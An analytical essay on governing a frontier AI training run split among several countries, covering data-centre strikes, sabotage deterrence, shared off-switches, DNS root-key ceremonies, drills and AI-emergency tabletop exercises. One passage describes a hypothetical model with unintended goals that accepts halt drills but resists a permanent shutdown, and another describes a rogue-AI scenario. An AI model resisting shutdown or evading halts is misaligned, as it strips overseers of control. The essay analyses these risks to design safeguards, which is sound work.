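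Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as expecting a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April, two months in, Amazon expected the disruption to last several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran had hit the data centres repeatedly by then.

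In mid-September, AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain network or one of its three zones in the Emirates (Cabral (2026), in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network*). A zone is a group of data centres that should keep working when another group fails. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

The strikes harmed the customers much less than the buildings. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company's statement that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. Similarly, an early Russian missile strike in 2022 hit a Ukrainian government data centre, but the government, which had just changed the law so that it could copy its data to servers abroad, kept working.

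These cases support both sides of the argument about MAIM. A few drones put large data centres out of use for longer than a 90-day run would have lasted, so a designer should treat any struck site as lost to the run. But customers' work moved to other sites, as a training run would if it had checkpoints in several countries and enough spare chips. Spare chips are harder to arrange than checkpoints, because a frontier run would need most of a very large site, while an ordinary cloud customer needs a tiny share of another region's capacity.

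Backups in the same region were not enough. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual precautions failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Google's fault-tolerance tests simulated chips failing one at a time. Sites in Canada, Norway and Japan are much harder to hit on the same day than sites around one gulf, but the members should still test the loss of several sites together.

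The attacks are weaker evidence of whether a government would start a war over a training run. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a model from being trained. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Still, the Emirates and Bahrain suffered for hosting an American company's computers, and other potential hosts will have noticed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates are now considering underground data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped governments would avoid this kind of hardening, though the motive here seems to be ordinary self-protection.

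### A run nobody can seize is less frightening

Rivals might attack because they fear that somebody will use the finished model to dominate them, or because they fear that nobody will be able to control it. Split custody reduces the first fear, because no single government can take the model and use it alone, but it may increase the second.

Suppose a rival believes that a run in one country has a 30% chance of ending in its own domination and a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control. If splitting the run across countries lowers the risk of domination to 10%, the total danger falls from 40% to 20%, so the rival has less reason to attack, and an attack is also harder. But if the rival thinks the split has made the run harder to halt, and raises its estimate for loss of control to 30%, the total is back at 40%. The members therefore need a joint halt that works, and outsiders must be able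 to see that it does.

The rival also has to believe the custodians are independent. In Forethought's plan, the United States has half the chips and probably most of the votes, and the other founders are its allies. Chinese planners would have good reason to see it as an American project with foreign branches. Chinese inspectors would reassure them somewhat, and a Chinese key share much more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to end in something like this, with several countries supervising a slow approach to superintelligence and sharing the benefits.

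### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that sabotage can do more than delay a project. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Attacks on computing hardware would be harder still if the machines were of different kinds and belonged to different organisations, as they would in a well-designed split run, because somebody would identify and contain the attack before it reached most of them. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to stop the other.

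A government that hopes for permanent security, or fears permanent defeat, is unlikely to give up a project just because a rival might delay it. The rival would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this a move from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the country regret it, and notes that punishment is usually less stable.

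Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, make a related objection. A country that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope not to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this argument and reply that the threat is useful even if the country continues, because the country has to spend money on protecting its sites that it could have spent on research. If it also refuses inspections, other countries learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold for some years, until governments can verify one another's promises, so delay is a large part of their aim.

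When a run is split across several countries, the threat of attack may work better against individual members than against the whole project. A host that withdraws keeps its chips, removes the risk of an attack on its own territory, and gives up only its share of one model.

Another dispute is whether anyone would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable line that nobody may cross, an attack that everyone can see coming and near-certain retaliation. They find that AI clearly lacks four of these and may lack the rest. Abecassis adds that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a government needs inspectors to tell when to carry out the threat.

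Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state disables a project because it is dangerous, so the state doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who attacked whom. They also think a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

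The first answer deals with some of the seven conditions but makes visibility more important, because a government has to judge a danger before any harm has occurred. A joint run is more visible than a secret national one because its sites are few, large and declared, and any outside inspectors it admits can report what it is doing.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a government would dare to carry out the threat. In 2018, the United States declared that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders could decide that they fear a nuclear war more than American superintelligence. Most people also regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as governments grasp the danger. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks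 and Khoja reply that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance.

That reply is reasonable for a national race to superintelligence, but much weaker for a run that nine governments share and outsiders inspect, because such a run is hardly one country's bid for dominance. An attacker would have to justify the attack by the risk of losing control of the AI, and would need good evidence that the members could not or would not halt the run themselves.

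### Leaving the sites exposed on purpose

Wildeford and Delaney observe that distributed training makes AI projects harder to disrupt by striking particular facilities. In a comment under their essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that governments might still agree to keep their computing power centralised because they value the stability that comes from being vulnerable. Split custody would work against such an agreement.

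The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy centralises the run at a few remote sites. As a last resort, a single state can attack them if the members' off-switches fail, for instance because somebody has captured the institution and disabled the switches. The attack needs no vote and no channel that the institution controls, and the remote locations are meant to keep deaths low. The strategy thus protects its members from a takeover by keeping the run easy to destroy, whereas splitting a run protects them because all the parts are hard to seize together.

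This last check has serious weaknesses. Only members with long-range weapons could use it, so a member without them, such as New Zealand, would depend on another government's judgement. A single government could strike on a false alarm, and the Gulf attacks suggest that the site would not be running again within six months. According to the proposal, a strike need not bring nuclear retaliation, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking any. But those two countries were already at war, and nobody knows how a nuclear power would respond to a peacetime strike.

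A split project can still adopt the easier parts of the advice. It can declare its sites, leave them above ground and keep them away from cities and from computers that hospitals or banks depend on. Canada, Norway and Australia have plenty of empty land, but the Netherlands and South Korea have little. Moving the Dutch share of the chips to Norway would leave an attacker with one fewer country to fight and give the Norwegian government more chips to seize, so the use of remote sites must not concentrate the chips in fewer countries.

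The members could also give an outside state that sees evidence of danger the right to halt training for 72 hours and send inspectors, on the same terms as a single custodian. A rival might abuse this right to slow the project down, but losing three days at nine sites would harm the members far less than one successful strike. A government that can halt training by sending a message also has much less reason to prepare to stop it by force.

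## Test a complete design before relying on it

Safeguards that work separately can undermine one another. A halt that only one custodian supports lapses after 72 hours to limit extortion. But if the governments need ten days to vote, training will resume a week before they decide. A reviewer therefore has to examine the whole design, preferably before the members have spent much on it.

### How to review a design

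1. List everything the run depends on, including sites, key shares, the synchroniser, the monitors and the inspectors' appointments, and who controls each. Include backups and emergency procedures, which are often the easiest way around a rule.
2. For each order (halt, continue, unlock, resume), find the smallest group that can give it and the smallest that can block it. Count members that would act together as one.
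3. Work out how each order could go wrong.
4. Put the design through a fixed set of situations and note what decides the outcome of each.
5. Rehearse wherever the outcome depends on people or equipment working as planned. Repeat the review when the members, chips or software change.

For step 3, safety engineers use STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which covers harmful orders as well as broken parts. For example, a stop order might never arrive, come when nothing is wrong, come too late or end too soon.

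*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI. In one of its scenarios, a system has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys a kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals. Such a model might accept a drill, because training resumes afterward, but resist a permanent halt. Drills should therefore test equipment the model can't influence, such as circuit breakers, and a reviewer should not count on the model's cooperation when assessing the design. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share such scenarios with governments, which could use them in exercises.

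### Four designs in six situations

The table compares four designs. The concentrated site has every chip on one campus, and any three of nine members can switch it off remotely. The split run has nine equal sites, each with a full copy of the model, and six of nine custodians must agree to renew licences or unlock checkpoints. In the rival's-reach design, taken from *Plan A*, each of two powers places its chips near the other, and the chips can't run without messages from the other power. The decentralised network has many small contributors and no coordinator.

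A design passes if no small group gains control and a justified halt can still take effect. The verdicts are judgements, because nobody has built or tested any of these designs at the frontier.

| Situation | Concentrated site, many switches | Split run, divided keys | Sites in a rival's reach | Decentralised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host seizes its site | Fail: the host has every chip and can tamper with the switches | Partial: it has a ninth of the chips but the whole model | Pass: the rival can switch off or destroy the chips | Pass: no country has many of the machines |
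| Several members collude | Partial: they can seize the run only with the host's help | Pass for up to five: continuing takes six | Fail: the two powers can agree to carry on | Partial: a few contributors may own most of the machines |
| One member demands payment | Partial: only the host can stop the run alone | Pass: the other eight can go on | Fail: either power can stop the other's chips | Pass: others can replace its machines |
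| An AI emergency at night | Pass: one order reaches every chip | Pass only with an automatic halt: a vote takes at least 38 hours | Partial: the rival can act alone but may fear for its own chips | Fail: nobody can order a halt |
| A government changes hands | Fail: a new host government inherits the whole run | Pass: one vote in nine changes | Partial: a new leader inherits the rival's switch | Pass: no government has a role |
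| An outside coalition demands a pause | Pass: there is one site to stop and inspect | Partial: four custodians have to be willing | Partial: both powers have to agree | Fail: nobody can accept the demand |

A reviewer should look first for failures that nobody could reverse, and only then compare how many tests each design passes. The decentralised network passes more tests than the concentrated site, but it fails in the two situations where people most need to stop the run, and some of the harm might be permanent.

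The split run does best here, but a member's demand for payment would make it fail if that member had half the chips or if the members had divided the model's layers among the hosts. Situations can also occur together. If exactly six custodians favour continuing, one election can end the run.

### What each kind of rehearsal can find

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would make the decisions talk through an imaginary crisis while a facilitator gives them new information. It takes a few hours and shows who thinks they are in charge, what participants don't know and which rules conflict. In a call-out drill, organizers contact the real custodians without warning and make them prove their identity. In a live drill, participants stop the chips, confirm the halt and restart the run.

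In the nine-country example, a full live drill would take 12 hours and 15 minutes, or 0.6% of a 90-day run. The members should hold the first one within a week of starting, when losing every checkpoint would set them back by at most a week. In another drill, one site's engineers should try to keep training after the stop order, because a drill in which every host cooperates doesn't test the order against a host that resists. Inspectors should know the schedule so that a host can't pass off a real seizure as a drill.

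A few successful drills don't prove much. If a weekly drill succeeds 13 times in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Sixty successes in a row would lower that limit to about 5%. Sites can acknowledge test messages every day with almost no effort, so the live drills only need to test breakers, licences and restarts.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

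The domain name system translates website names into the addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that the system's answers are genuine, and the signatures all depend on one root key. IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that manages the key, keeps it in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a device, so five would have to stay away to prevent a signing. If the devices fail, recovering the key from an encrypted backup takes five of seven shares. The officers and share holders must come from outside IANA, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records. The share holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The policy sets and publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, presumably because the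 security depends on who holds the cards and who is watching.

About four times a year, officers from around the world meet at one of the sites to sign the keys for the coming months. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a talk by the head of IANA, describes the ceremony. Staff follow a published script while outside witnesses watch in person and online, and anyone with a concern can interrupt. Staff record every departure from the script and hold a debriefing afterwards.

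For ten years, the staff who ran the root KSK ceremonies had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, maintenance workers couldn't open a safe because the bolt didn't move after the lock accepted the combination. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) mentions the complete replica in Virginia as a possible alternative, but a locksmith drilled the safe instead. The drilling took about 20 hours over two days and set off some of the lock's defences against burglars. Meanwhile, the staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open.

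The officers were present, but a jammed bolt kept them from the equipment and delayed the ceremony by four days. No voting threshold protects against that. The failure was safe because the key stayed locked up, and the delay did no harm because the ceremony was to sign material for April to June. A training run with two-day chip licences would have stopped during such a delay. That would also be safe, but the run would lose up to four days of training, so each custodian should have a spare signing device in a separate building.

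### What changed in the pandemic

The next ceremony was due on 23 April 2020, when most of the officers could not travel. Murphy reported that parts of the internet could have stopped working in July if nobody held it (*Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, 2020). IANA had designed its sites so that staff could work without the usual number of officers in an emergency, but Davies admits that it had not clearly defined what counted as an emergency.

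ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) describes a plan for a ceremony with only seven people on site. IANA moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, and four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four employees in the Los Angeles area. The officers followed by video and could interrupt. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three, stored the surplus and released it in three-month portions, so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021.

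IANA did this openly, with the approval of ICANN's board, and it worked. But one organisation's staff temporarily held four credentials when three were enough. They also signed far in advance, which in a training run would make weekly consent a formality. The members of a joint project would be under less pressure, because a lapse would only idle their chips, but they should still agree on emergency rules beforehand. Each custodian could name a deputy from its own country, so that illness or a travel ban doesn't give the host control of its credential.

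IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff bypass the officers by drilling open their deposit boxes, on film, if the officers can't come and the signatures are about to expire. This is reasonable for a signing key, because IANA mainly wants to prevent *undetected* access and can replace a stolen key. A joint project can't replace stolen weights, so it should not give a host's staff a similar way to unlock a checkpoint.

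Replacing the root key is slow, though. A timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that the pandemic delayed a replacement planned for 2021 because the key holders could not travel. It gives 11 October 2026 as the date of the new key's first use.

*Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) calls the dispersal of roles around the world "your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat like the pandemic. More sites, including some outside the United States, might help, but the paper points out that each would need staff and protection. Each would also stand unused for longer between ceremonies, giving intruders more time to act and faults more time to develop. A joint project's spare sites would have the same drawback unless it used them regularly.

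### Exercises for AI emergencies

Governments have started to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly in tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that RAND began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the American president's national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

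In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Until then, they could not settle on a response, because they would need to confront China if it was behind the attack but work with it if a rogue AI was. In all four sessions, players questioned whether the United States could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. They had no plan for doing so and didn't know which systems to disconnect first. Players in one session added that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate a response.

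A joint project has an easier task because it knows where its chips are. But an escaped model could also be running on other chips, and member governments might blame one another before they understood what had happened. Tabletop exercises should therefore include an alarm that at first looks like sabotage by a member.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and international negotiations were too slow to help.

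The state had also funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Every government in a joint run would be in this position, which is another reason to let a duty officer or an automatic trigger stop the run before ministers meet.

Other exercises had different players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. In May 2026, the United Nations' computing centre ran a simulation in Geneva for technology and security staff from international organisations (UNICC, 2026). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios it holds preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. It also reports that the industry's planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members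 of Congress.

These exercises are good at revealing missing plans and unclear authority, but a discussion would not have found the jammed safe in California. Europe's 2026 cyber exercise, which was not about AI, went further by making participants follow the real procedure for calling in the EU's reserve of incident responders, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). No published exercise seems to have given several governments a shared off-switch and made them use it, so a joint project would probably have to run the first such exercise itself.

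### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for measured results, including the worst ones, and accept estimates only for what nobody can safely test:

- The time from a stop order to a confirmed halt at the last site. The nine-country example allows 12 hours and 15 minutes.
- The number of custodians who answered within an hour of an unannounced call, including at night and on public holidays. If fewer than six answer, the duty officers can't quickly end a false alarm.
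- The smallest groups that could continue or stop the run, after counting close allies as one and including every emergency procedure.
- The number of key shares whose holders proved within the past month that they still had them.
- How long a site kept training when its engineers tried to ignore a halt.
- How many days the largest host would need to finish alone, starting from the newest checkpoint it could have copied.
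- The share of planted warnings that duty officers wrongly dismissed, and the number of false alarms that stopped the run.
- The faults from earlier drills that nobody has fixed, and how long each has been open.
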